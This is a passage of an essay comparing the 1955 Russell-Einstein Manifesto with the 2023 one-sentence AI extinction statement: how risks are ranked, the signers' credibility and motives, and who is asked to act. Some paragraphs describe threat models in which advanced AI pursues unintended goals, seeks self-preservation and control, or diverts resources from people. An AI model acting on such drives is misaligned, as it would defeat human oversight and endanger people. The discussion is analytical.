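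On the weakest reading, "alongside" makes AI extinction *one item in a portfolio*. An investor who holds both bonds and shares doesn't claim that they are alike or equally valuable. Similarly, a government could give AI extinction some of its attention, with the amount depending on what extra effort would achieve. Hendrycks seemed to mean something like this when he said that societies can manage several risks at once. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* applied the same idea to dangers within AI. It listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization beside extinction and argued that one remedy, such as legal liability for developers, could reduce several of them.

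People can accept one of these readings and reject another. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten thousand chance of causing extinction may want a few researchers to work on it, which fits the portfolio reading, and still think nuclear war matters much more. Someone else may think the two dangers are equally grave but that nothing useful can yet be done about AI, and so give it no share of the budget.

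There is some evidence that many AI experts hold a mixed view of this sort. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both. About one in ten of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts as a whole, and he did not ask about the word "alongside". But his results show that people can be concerned about a risk without ranking it highly.

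Other people reject the comparison because they think it ranks AI too low. The Alignment Forum commenter who complained about the missing probability also argued that nuclear war cannot cause extinction, so it is "not properly alongside" AI. The commenter still welcomed the statement as a step that probably couldn't be skipped. Krueger, who had proposed the single sentence, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the issue should be every nation's number one foreign policy priority. *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (Krueger, 2026) keeps the opening words of the 2023 sentence but changes "a global priority" to "an overriding priority", which rules out the portfolio reading. Krueger's reason is that all other efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

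### Where the idea of ranking risks came from

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for ranking extinction above ordinary disasters. He described the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), severity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. An existential risk has the widest scope, because it affects all or nearly all future generations, and crushing severity. For any given probability, it is therefore the most serious kind of risk.

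Bostrom supported this with a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and history might continue for a very long time.

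Bostrom then estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, about 10 quadrillion lives of normal length are still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as "an aid to prioritization" for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, not as an absolute principle.

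The argument assumes, as Bostrom stated openly, that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring possible people into existence will reject the figure of 10 quadrillion. They will still think extinction is terrible, but mainly because it would kill everyone alive.

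Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, uses a related method to choose between causes. Its members ask how large a problem is (scale), how few resources it already gets (neglectedness) and how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability). One way to combine the tests is to multiply three quantities:

- the good done by solving 1% of the problem
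- the percentage of the problem solved by increasing resources by 1%
- the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources

The middle units cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The last quantity is larger for a neglected problem, because a dollar is a larger fraction of a small budget.

In the replies to *Statement on AI Extinction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, two readers disagreed about these tests. One asked why the ozone layer shouldn't be on a list of major risks, and the other answered that the problem had been easy to solve, since governments only had to regulate a couple of hundred factories. The first reader thought that a risk should count as major because of the damage it would do if nobody intervened. The first was judging by scale and the second by tractability, and the 2023 sentence does not specify which of them makes something a priority.

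Bostrom's paper probably had some influence on the statement's wording, although nobody has documented a direct link. Its title contains "global priority", and the people who welcomed the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum were familiar with its argument. But "global priority" is an ordinary phrase, and neither Krueger, in his testimony, nor the Center, in its newsletter, mentioned a source for it. Krueger traced his own concern to online lectures by Geoffrey Hinton that he followed in 2012. The list of risks is older than the paper. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an account of Oxford research written for a British review of universities, describes a 2008 collection, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, that included nuclear war, biological weapons and AI among the risks.

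The statement also departs from the paper by placing extinction next to pandemics in general, whereas Bostrom's argument puts it far above a pandemic that kills millions. The two may use the word "extinction" differently. By "humanity" Bostrom meant intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its biology. If AI systems killed every human and then built a civilisation of their own, most readers of the 2023 sentence would call that extinction, but Bostrom might class it as a "flawed realization" of humanity's potential, another of his four types of existential catastrophe.

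### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an official wants to rank three dangers over the coming century by expected deaths, the probability of each multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The probabilities and death tolls below are invented, except for the figure of 8 billion people now alive. The last column multiplies the chance of extinction by Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives.

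| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance that it ends the species | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 20% | 100 million | 20 million | 0.002% | 200 billion |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 2 billion | 100 million | 0.005% | 500 billion |
| AI extinction, high guess | 5% | 8 billion | 400 million | 5% | 500 trillion |
| AI extinction, middle guess | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | 1% | 100 trillion |
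| AI extinction, low guess | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 0.1% | 10 trillion |

If the official counts only people alive today, AI extinction ranks first with the high guess about AI, second after nuclear war with the middle guess, and last with the low guess. It ranks above nuclear war if its chance exceeds 1.25% and below the pandemic if its chance is under 0.25%. Expert opinion varies much more widely than that. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero.

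If future generations count as much as people alive now, AI extinction comes first on all three guesses. It would lose first place only if its probability fell below 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The number of people a disaster kills immediately hardly matters on this assumption, because Bostrom's future population is more than a million times larger than the present one. The ranking depends on each disaster's chance of ending the species, so the invented 0.005% for nuclear war affects it heavily. The signers of the 1955 manifesto would have given a far higher probability.

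The size of a risk does not by itself determine where to spend the next billion dollars. Suppose the money would remove 1% of the pandemic risk, because laboratories and health agencies already know what to do with it, but only 0.01% of the AI risk. On the middle guess, and counting only people alive now, spending it on pandemics would save 200,000 lives on average, and spending it on AI would save 8,000. If future lives count, spending it on AI would save more, about 10 billion lives compared with 2 billion. An official who counts only people alive now can therefore agree that AI extinction is the larger danger and still spend the next billion on pandemics.

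Some people would set the probability of AI extinction so low that it drops off the list. Bostrom argued against doing this too confidently, because the analysis itself might be wrong. If an expert calculates a chance of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and a 10% chance of extinction if it does, then the overall chance is about one in a thousand. This is a good argument against false precision, but it also applies to the nuclear and pandemic estimates, and the result now depends almost entirely on the 10%, which is another guess.

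### Is AI like the other two dangers?

COVID-19 has killed millions of people, and the atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Critics find it odd to list extinction by AI, which is only a possibility, next to two kinds of event that have already happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought the 2023 statement and its news coverage focused on exactly the right thing. One commenter on his post estimated that scientists have trillions of data points or more on climate change, but perhaps a hundred on AI. The commenter still agreed with the statement because it required so little, and objected only to calling people who reject AI risk "deniers".

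Defenders reply that demanding precedents would mean dismissing every extinction risk. Bostrom told the journal Global Policy that existential catastrophe "has never happened in all of human history", and if it had, nobody would be here to record it. In his 2013 paper he accepted that humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years makes it unlikely that a natural disaster will end it this century, but argued that we can infer little from this about technologies that did not exist for most of that time. The Future of Humanity Institute added that nuclear weapons were once unimaginable.

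Hendrycks made a similar point in the press release when he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". The pandemic may have surprised the public, but it did not surprise epidemiologists, who had the influenza of 1918 and many other outbreaks to learn from. His example is a good reason to listen to specialists before a disaster, though it is weaker evidence that AI researchers can foresee extinction as epidemiologists could foresee another pandemic.

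The best reply to the critics seems to be that a full-scale nuclear war has not happened either, and that the manifesto's signers warned of one with little more evidence than bomb tests and the fallout on a fishing boat. But physicists could measure the fallout from one bomb and estimate what hundreds would do. Historians can also study close calls. The Center for AI Safety, in an overview of catastrophic AI risks, counts more than a dozen occasions on which the world narrowly avoided nuclear war, including one in 1962 when the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov vetoed the firing of a nuclear torpedo. For AI, researchers have to extrapolate from improving capabilities and much smaller failures, and they disagree about how far they can extrapolate.

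In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI wrote that he respected the signers he had met, but that they had given "no tangible scenario" for how extinction might occur. He argued that extinction is "a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations." Of the eight categories of risk on the Center's website, he found only weaponization a plausible route to extinction, and even there the main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which treaties already ban.

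Krueger gave an explanation of that kind to the Canadian committee. Companies are trying to build systems that are much smarter than people and can act on their own. Nobody knows how to give such systems exactly the goals their designers intend. Even a small error might lead a system to divert the resources people need to survive towards its own goals. He said that testing can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

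The experts in Field's survey disagreed about the steps in this account. Of his respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. But 37% thought that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Someone who holds either of the last two views will find the comparison with nuclear war exaggerated. The survey also found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or people who already worry might be the ones who look them up.

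People also disagree about timing. Schneier agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three critics of the statement, who thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. They concluded that more urgent harms from AI deserved more weight. In his January 2026 essay, Krueger expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years. The expected-deaths calculation leaves out timing, since it counts a death in ten years the same as a death in ninety. But a distant danger can leave people more time to learn before acting than a near one with the same expected toll.

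Defenders can also point out that some people who know the other dangers well did not object to the comparison. The signers listed by the Center for AI Safety include Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter. As Schneier's case shows, though, we can't tell from a signature which reading the signer had in mind.

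The research is too uncertain to support the objection that nuclear war cannot cause extinction. *Extinction of the Human Species*, an academic review of possible causes, stresses how deeply uncertain the subject is and counts both nuclear weapons and AI among the new threats to civilisation that people have created. Even if the objection is right, it weakens only the equal-importance reading, and only for people who care much more about extinction than about the deaths of a few billion. For the same-class reading, it is enough that a nuclear war would wreck many societies.

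### Where the three dangers overlap

A reader objected in a comment on Schneier's post that machine learning is a broad tool, whereas pandemics and nuclear war are threats that arise from the tools of medicine and physics. The 2023 sentence partly avoids this objection because it names extinction as the danger and AI as the source. But ranking the three is still difficult, because one tool can worsen the dangers that arise from another.

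The clearest example is in the Center for AI Safety's own overview. It warns that an AI assistant could give non-experts designs and instructions for a biological weapon, and notes that in 2022 researchers repurposed a medical AI system and generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within hours. Suppose that, in the worked example, AI raises the probability of a severe pandemic from 20% to 25%. That adds 5 million expected deaths, and the official has to decide whether to count them under pandemics or AI. Counting them under both would exaggerate the total, and moving them from one to the other changes how the two compare.

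The risk of nuclear war also overlaps with the risk from AI. The Center worries that automated retaliation could turn a minor accident into a major war, and recommends that humans supervise decisions as grave as launching nuclear weapons. A nuclear war started by a machine's mistake would be both an AI disaster and a nuclear one.

This makes little difference on the portfolio reading, because an official choosing between projects can assess what each would prevent without first sorting the deaths by cause. The Center recommends monitoring wastewater to detect new pathogens early, which would help against an outbreak whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or someone using a chatbot.

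## Whom does each warning address, and what entitles its signers to speak?

Few readers of either warning can check what a hydrogen bomb does to the upper atmosphere or what a future AI system might do to its makers, so they have to decide whose estimates to trust. The organisers therefore needed signers whom readers would believe. In 1955 the main objections came from scientists who refused to sign, while in 2023 they came from people who distrusted some of the signers.

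### The readers Russell had in mind

The manifesto opens with a call for scientists to meet, which owes much to Joliot-Curie, who had pressed for a conference. The resolution at the end, which the Nuclear Museum prints with the eleven names, asks a congress of scientists, which did not yet exist, to subscribe first, and then scientists everywhere and the public. Because the resolution is a request to governments, a member of the public who subscribes to it endorses a message to somebody else.

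Russell also approached governments directly. According to a press report that Pritchard (2017) reproduces, he told reporters that he was sending the statement to the heads of states that had nuclear weapons or would soon have them, and to China. In the covering letter (*A statement on nuclear weapons*), he hoped that the recipient would "give public expression" to their opinion, because he wanted the other side to hear the answers.

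The signers use "you" for a narrower audience than "mankind". In the version reproduced by Pugwash, "you" first appears where they ask readers to put aside their strong feelings about the world's conflicts. That request only applies to people who have such feelings, so the signers were mainly addressing partisans for and against Communism, and asking them to read as if they were not partisans.

### The universal audience

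Three years later the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his collaborator Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca described this kind of appeal in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They argued that speakers always fit their arguments to an audience as they imagine it. A bishop who quotes scripture to a congregation addresses a particular audience and starts from what its members already believe. A speaker who claims that an argument should hold for anyone addresses what they called the universal audience, meaning all reasonable people as the speaker pictures them.

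The universal audience exists only as a standard that speakers set for themselves, which is to rely on nothing that a reasonable person could reject. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca saw that people differ in whom they picture as reasonable, and that a speaker can always protect the claim to universality by dismissing anyone who disagrees as unreasonable.

Russell's promise to use no word that would appeal to one group over another comes close to this standard, and most of his premises meet it. Hardly anyone wants the species to disappear, and even Hook, who thought freedom worth the risk of nuclear war, did not want that. The claims about fallout meet the standard less easily because readers had to take them on trust, though physicists in any country could check them.

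The vocabulary caused more trouble, because the resolution urges governments to find "peaceful means" of settling disputes, and in 1955 many people in the West associated the word "peace" with one side. Barnett and Smith (2017) argue in *‘Peace with a Capital P’* that factions of the British peace movement gave the word different meanings. Communists controlled the British Peace Committee. Other organisations, such as the pacifist Peace Pledge Union, tried to keep their distance from it, but the public linked the movement with Communism until the mid-1950s.

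The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn declined to sign partly for this reason. In a letter quoted in *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson 2013), a study of the replies in Russell's archive, he complained that the eastern side had misused "peace-resolution" and "peace-conference" for propaganda. He added that Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders had all declared that they hated war, so he doubted that another request for peace would have any effect. An appeal to everyone has to persuade informed, reasonable readers like Siegbahn, who did not dispute the danger but had already heard such language from people he did not believe.

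### Scientists speaking as human beings

Russell wanted scientists as signers for two reasons, neither of which applies to human beings in general. The first was detachment. He told Joliot-Curie in February 1955 that men capable of it ought to manage "an intellectual neutrality", however partial their feelings. The second was that he thought scientists had a special responsibility, because their work had unintentionally caused the danger. He gave Einstein this reason in April, adding that inviting people in other fields would make it harder to avoid politics.

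Signers who speak "as human beings" claim the same standing as their readers, but they claim much more when they report what the experts think. Their boldest claim is that an expert's views do not depend on his politics. In the passage quoted in *The Einstein-Russell Manifesto*, they say that these views depend only, "so far as our researches have revealed", on how much each expert knows, but they do not describe the researches. If the men who know most are always the gloomiest, then anyone less gloomy must know less, and the signers can dismiss a dissenting expert without hearing him. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca saw this danger in claims to speak for all reasonable people.

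The refusals also complicate the claim. Lord Adrian, whom Russell had quoted in the 1954 broadcast, was informally involved with the bodies investigating the risks of hydrogen bomb tests. Homi Bhabha, an Indian nuclear physicist, belonged to a group collecting data on the weapons' effects. Adrian told Russell that the immediate destruction in a major war would be enough to return the world to the dark ages. But he wanted the committees studying fallout to report first, and thought a pronouncement might only emphasise "our ignorance". His closeness to the research made him more cautious about the claim on which the manifesto most depended.

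Russell's solution was to divide the signers' roles. He wrote to Muller in July 1955 that a conference of scientists should not discuss how to avoid war, a political question on which they had "no special competence". In a later speech he said that scientists had met their collective responsibility once they had explained in simple language what a nuclear war would involve, and that they did anything more as citizens. On this account, the signers speak as scientists about the effects of the bomb and as human beings when they ask for an end to war.

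This is coherent, but the manifesto does not show where one role stops and the other starts, and each signature covers both. A reader who trusts Einstein about physics may easily trust him about abolishing war too. Born was not an expert on the bomb and spoke more from conscience than from knowledge. He told Russell that he had never taken an active part in nuclear physics or its applications, but felt responsible for what physics had "collectively done".

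### The scientists who declined

Ten of the fifteen people on the list that Einstein approved never signed, including the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn and Li Sze Kuang of China. That left Infeld, in Poland, as the only signer who lived under a Communist government. Russell had balanced his signers' opinions, but none of them came from either of the two largest Communist states.

Nickerson finds from what the other eight wrote that several of them saw no need for the statement. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained the structure of the atom, told Russell that the perils were "now common knowledge" and asked what new information a declaration could contain. He also worried that it might interfere with a United Nations conference that summer, where scientists from many countries would meet for open discussion for the first time. Harold Urey, an American chemist, told the *New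 York Times* that the effort was futile and everybody already knew what the statement said.

Russell mainly wanted governments to admit something in public, which they could fail to do however much they knew. Bohr's and Urey's objection would be decisive if he had mainly wanted to inform people. Wolfgang Pauli, an Austrian physicist, addressed Russell's actual aim more directly. He wrote that influencing governments would take an ethical force that scientists "as an isolated group" could not supply, and he doubted that enough physicists would agree on the resolution anyway.

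Adrian and Bhabha agreed with Russell that scientists owe their authority to detachment, but they declined to sign for that very reason, which Russell should have found uncomfortable. Adrian wanted to remain "an impartial advisor", and Bhabha thought that committing himself in advance would prejudice his group's work, though he said he might make a statement once that work was finished. Whether they were right depends on how soon the evidence would arrive and how much harm delay could do.

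Others objected to signing alongside Communists. Urey wrote that he had nothing against Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democracies, and mentioned Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in the Revolutionary War. Western Communists on the list, such as Joliot-Curie, were therefore harder for him to accept than a Soviet official would have been. The German chemist Otto Hahn was preparing the Mainau declaration with Born and feared that appearing beside Communists would damage it. Born reported that Infeld himself had suggested limiting the Mainau signers to non-Communist Westerners.

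Alexander Haddow, a British cancer researcher, was less definite. He said he would feel "a little presumptuous" unless the British signers were more representative of the country's science. Nickerson suspects that Powell and Rotblat were too radical for him, since Powell had Communist sympathies and Rotblat's disclosures about the hydrogen bomb had caused an uproar in the House of Lords. After the launch Haddow congratulated Russell on his courage and wrote that he now wondered "whether I may have failed in my duty".

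Their caution had a basis, because Joliot-Curie's World Peace Council had organised the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a petition for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons that gained over a million signatures in Britain alone. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* recounts how the appeal's mild wording avoided any attack on capitalism, although the ban would have suited the Soviet Union militarily. Readers who remembered it had some reason to ask who was behind the next mildly worded appeal. When a correspondent suggested working with the Communist *Daily Worker*, Russell answered that he would want to be sure of non-Communist support first. But he reportedly told Joliot-Curie in Paris that he was anxious to work with him precisely because Joliot-Curie was a Communist.

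Even signers could doubt their own standing. Muller turned down Russell's request to help recruit American scientists for the conference, saying that the American public would suspect anyone who met Communist delegates. He thought the task needed people whom their governments favoured, such as the physicist Arthur Compton, and did not count himself among them. Russell and Rotblat sent out 64 invitations to the conference, which was finally held in 1957, and 22 scientists came. Rotblat recalled that many of the others had previous engagements and that some suspected a hidden political motive.

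### An anti-Communist's credentials

Russell himself was hard to portray as a friend of Moscow. McMaster University recounts that he staunchly defended the Cold War policies of Western governments in the late 1940s. During the Berlin airlift, the British Foreign Office invited him to help persuade Berliners that resisting the Soviet Union was worthwhile. *Bertrand Russell as Cold War Propagandist* (Bone, 2005) reports that he also wrote for Background Books, a series that a secretive section of the Foreign Office subsidised as anti-Communist propaganda. In 1954 an American anti-Communist group urged him to withdraw a birthday tribute to Einstein because of who was organising the event. He refused, saying everybody knew he was "at least as hostile to communism as Senator McCarthy".

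Russell had once gone further than defending Western policy. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In a letter of May 1948 transcribed by BRACERS, Russell said he had then urged the countries favouring international control to form an alliance and "threaten Russia with war" unless it joined them and allowed inspection. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that this was a conditional threat meant to prevent a war. But such a threat works only if the people making it are prepared to carry it out, so the distinction does not fully answer the charge that he advocated preventive war.

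Russell weakened his defenders' case in a 1959 BBC interview, quoted in The Spectator (1996). Asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Communism, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Blitz thinks Russell's later accounts of what he had said were less accurate than his earlier ones, and the 1948 letter is better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

This history made Russell more credible to anti-Communists, who could see that he was not urging peace out of sympathy for the Soviet Union. It made him less credible to Soviet readers, who might reasonably wonder why a man who had recently favoured threatening their country was now speaking for the whole species. Joliot-Curie and Infeld helped to answer that doubt, so the Communist names that drove away Urey and Hahn also made the manifesto more than a Western statement.

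### Signers addressing one another

Unlike the manifesto, the 2023 sentence contains neither "we" nor "you". In its preamble, the Center for AI Safety names the people the organisers had in mind, noting that "AI experts, journalists, policymakers, and the public" were increasingly discussing the risks of AI. It says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "also" take the most severe risks seriously. The word "also" suggests a reader who is already worried and may feel alone in that worry.

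Bohr had also used the phrase "common knowledge," but in its everyday sense, to mean that most people knew about the bomb. In the stricter sense that suits the preamble, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. The difference matters when people are afraid to speak. Suppose ten colleagues all privately worry that AI could cause extinction, and each would admit it if three others had done so first. Nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. If someone quietly collects the ten names and publishes them together, nobody has to go first. All ten learn that the others are worried, and that the others know they are worried too.

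Krueger described a similar silence to the Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that for most of his time in the field human extinction was "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He believes this delayed public discussion by years. Yoshua Bengio, who supervised him in Montreal and shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, used to attribute fears of human extinction to reading too much science fiction. In 2023 Bengio's name appeared second on the list of signatories, after Hinton's.

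Hendrycks saw the same problem when he called the statement a "coming-out". He told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", though many of them expressed concern in private. Krueger, however, recalls that when he first looked for the experts' views, soon after 2012, "nobody was really thinking about it". Publishing names could not have helped then, because it works by creating common knowledge among people who already share a belief but hide it.

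On 30 May 2023, it became common knowledge that certain people had endorsed a particular sentence. Not all of them expected AI to threaten the species, as Schneier, one of the signers, made clear two days later. Treating the signatures as a poll on extinction would therefore overstate how many signers held that view.

Russell wanted something similar from governments, since Malenkov's case had shown what could happen to a leader who admitted the danger alone. He used the resolution and his covering letter to ask for public acknowledgements, whereas the organisers of the 2023 statement had collected the first several hundred before they published it.

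### Were the company heads advertising?

The executives on the list attracted the most suspicion. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, an article in the *Independent*, compared the statement to "a reverse marketing campaign", in which companies boast that their products are powerful enough to end the world. He asked whom the companies were addressing, since they were building the technology themselves. He also thought the comparison with pandemics made the dangers look like a natural hazard, when every dangerous AI results from its developers' choices. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to a man shouting "hold me back!", though he told the magazine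 that most of them meant well.

Timnit Gebru, who founded Baker's institute, objected that some of the alarm came from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also suspected an ideological motive. They use the acronym TESCREAL for overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and think that many followers care more about a distant, technologically enhanced future than about people alive today. On this view, "extinction" might mean the loss of that future. Some signers may think this way, but Krueger does not fit the description. He told the committee that even if companies kept control of superintelligent AI at first, it would later replace people throughout society, which he counted among the dangers.

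Critics also worried that regulation would come to serve the firms it was supposed to restrain, which economists call regulatory capture. Roose reported that Altman had told the Senate that month that AI needed government intervention, and that he supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models. A large company can afford a licensing process more easily than a small rival. The 2023 sentence does not mention licences, but people who believe that AI might cause extinction are more likely to accept them.

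It is hard to tell from companies' behaviour which motive the signers had. Meta's leaders had not signed, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its press release. Their absence might count against the idea that the statement was good advertising for AI companies. But Meta had begun sharing its models with outside researchers, so strict licensing might have hurt it more than its competitors. Its absence therefore fits the suspicion that the signers wanted regulation for commercial advantage about as well as it fits the idea that they were sincere.

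The best reply to the charge of self-interest is to look at the signers who are not executives. Of the first fifty names on the Center's list, 21 are affiliated with a technology company, not counting Bill Gates, who is listed with his own firm. Most of the others are academics, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Professors at Chinese universities and the research chief of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence also signed, so the list crosses today's political divisions more widely than Bertrand Russell's crossed those of his time. Hinton no longer worked for Google. Professors can have grants, shares or reputations at stake that their affiliations do not reveal, but few of them stood to gain from a licensing regime.

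This weakens the charge against the statement more than the charge against the companies. A warning can be true even if some of those who repeat it profit from it, and Griffin called the danger "very real indeed". Readers who discount the executives' signatures can still accept the claim on the strength of the other signatures. However, the organisers made discounting more tempting by putting the heads of the leading laboratories first among the notable signatories in the press release, which encouraged readers to think of the signers as industry leaders.

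Some people would give the executives' signatures extra weight because testimony is more believable when it goes against the witness's own interest. Critics deny that signing went against the executives' interest, since the sentence committed them to nothing and they could go on competing to build the technology. By contrast, Eric Burhop, the physicist who had helped to negotiate Joliot-Curie's signature, told Russell that the difficulty of obtaining it showed how seriously Joliot-Curie had taken the matter.

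The manifesto's signers were also harder to accuse of advertising, because they were generally not building bombs in 1955. Rotblat had left the wartime bomb project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its own. The signers still had something to gain. Nickerson thinks that scientists joined the peace movement partly to relieve their consciences and to make physics respectable again, when Russell could describe their public image as "merchants of death". That interest was milder than a company's interest in revenue, and speaking out against the bomb served it openly.

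The Columbia Journalism Review asked John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, how AI developers' warnings about their own creation, if suspect, differed from those of the *Bulletin*, which veterans of the bomb project had founded in 1945. Mecklin did not really answer, saying only that the magazine published a variety of views. He thought the AI warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously.

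The founders of the *Bulletin* had already seen their bomb used, while the AI companies were still developing more powerful systems. A closer parallel is the Franck Report of June 1945, in which scientists on the bomb project in Chicago advised the US Secretary of War against using the weapon on civilians. Like the company heads, they warned about something their own organisation was still building. But they had no product to sell and did not control the project, and the government ignored their advice.

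## Who must act, according to each warning?

Russell and his co-signers asked scientists to confer, readers to set their loyalties aside, the public to endorse the resolution, and governments to acknowledge that a world war cannot serve their ends. The 2023 sentence on AI does not mention any person, company or government that could act.

### From scientists to governments

The manifesto's signers thought ignorance was a large part of the problem, so people who understood the bomb should speak first. In the text that Pugwash reproduces, they write that "even many men in positions of authority" have not realized what a nuclear war would involve. According to McMaster University, Russell regarded an authoritative statement of scientific opinion as a modest but crucial first step. Once scientists had explained the danger, the public could support the resolution, and officials would find it easier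 to publicly admit what they had learned.

The signers do not explain how the public would move a government, and they don't mention voting, protest or refusing to work on weapons. A British reader could at least question a candidate for Parliament, but a Soviet reader could do little beyond subscribing to the resolution. The plan therefore depends on governments choosing to change, though the signers fear these same governments will start the war. Scientists did act on the appeal. According to Pugwash's *Manifesto*, it led directly to the 1957 conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, from which the organisation takes its name.

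The signers are vaguest about the biggest step. They write that "the abolition of war will demand distasteful limitations of national sovereignty" but don't say who would give up sovereignty or who would receive it. The limitations could take the form of a treaty, a court with binding powers or the world government that Einstein wanted. The resolution doesn't mention sovereignty, so a government could accept all of it, announce that a world war would be pointless and keep all its existing powers.

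### A sentence with nobody in it

In the 2023 statement, the thing that should be a global priority is "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". The grammar does not require anybody to do the mitigating. Supplying a subject changes the demand a good deal:

- Governments should make mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.
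- AI companies should make mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.
- The public should make mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Governments fit the rest of the sentence best, because they already run health agencies and negotiate arms treaties. If governments are meant, the signatories are asking for laws, money and diplomacy, and a citizen could check the result by comparing budgets. The company heads who signed would be asking somebody else to restrain them.

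If companies were the subject, the list of risks would be odd, because AI companies do not run vaccination campaigns or negotiate treaties. Inside a company, safety competes with revenue and the date of the next release, so a version with any force would say that safety should rank with, or above, both. Altman and the other executives would then have made a promise that their employees could hold them to.

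Members of the public can't test AI systems or inspect data centres, so if the sentence were addressed to them, it would be a request for their attention and votes, and perhaps for patience if safety rules delayed useful products. That request comes closest to what the manifesto's signers asked of ordinary people.

Because the sentence mentions pandemics and nuclear war, the organisers may have mainly had governments in mind, but signatories did not have to share that view. Executives could sign it to ask for regulation, and activists to complain about executives.

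The organisers did name actors outside the sentence. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks said that "the AI industry and governments around the world" needed to confront the risk seriously, and that it was not too early to set up institutions. He didn't say how industry and governments should divide the work. Roose reported that Altman had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the release that "we want to work with the government" to prevent harm. Altman presented the government as the companies' partner, which is not a regulator's usual role.

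### Alarm without action

Nello Cristianini, the professor of AI who had objected in Freethink that the signers described no route to extinction, thought this left readers with "a generic sense of alarm, without any possible actions we can take." He made the same complaint about the open letter of March 2023, though that letter had at least asked for a pause. He believed that scientists have a duty to understand the problems AI can create and do their best to solve them, starting by naming and describing them.

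Hendrycks had told Roose why the sentence left out remedies before Cristianini's article appeared, and his reason is a fair explanation of why it contains no policy. His reason doesn't answer Cristianini's point about scenarios, because the organisers could have described a danger without proposing a remedy. They might have replied that signers disagreed about the scenarios too. Schneier, who signed without believing in the extinction risk at all, would presumably have refused to sign a more detailed sentence.

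Cristianini probably overstated how much depends on having a scenario. A government can require developers to report accidents, or pay for research into how AI systems fail, before anybody agrees on how a catastrophe would unfold. But somebody has to do these things, and a worried reader in June 2023 could not tell from the AI statement whether to write to a minister, boycott a company or study machine learning. A reader in 1955 could at least subscribe to the resolution.

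### An atomic agency for AI

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) eight days before the statement. It was the most detailed account any signers had given of who should act. It discussed AI systems far more capable than people in most fields, which the three thought might exist within ten years.

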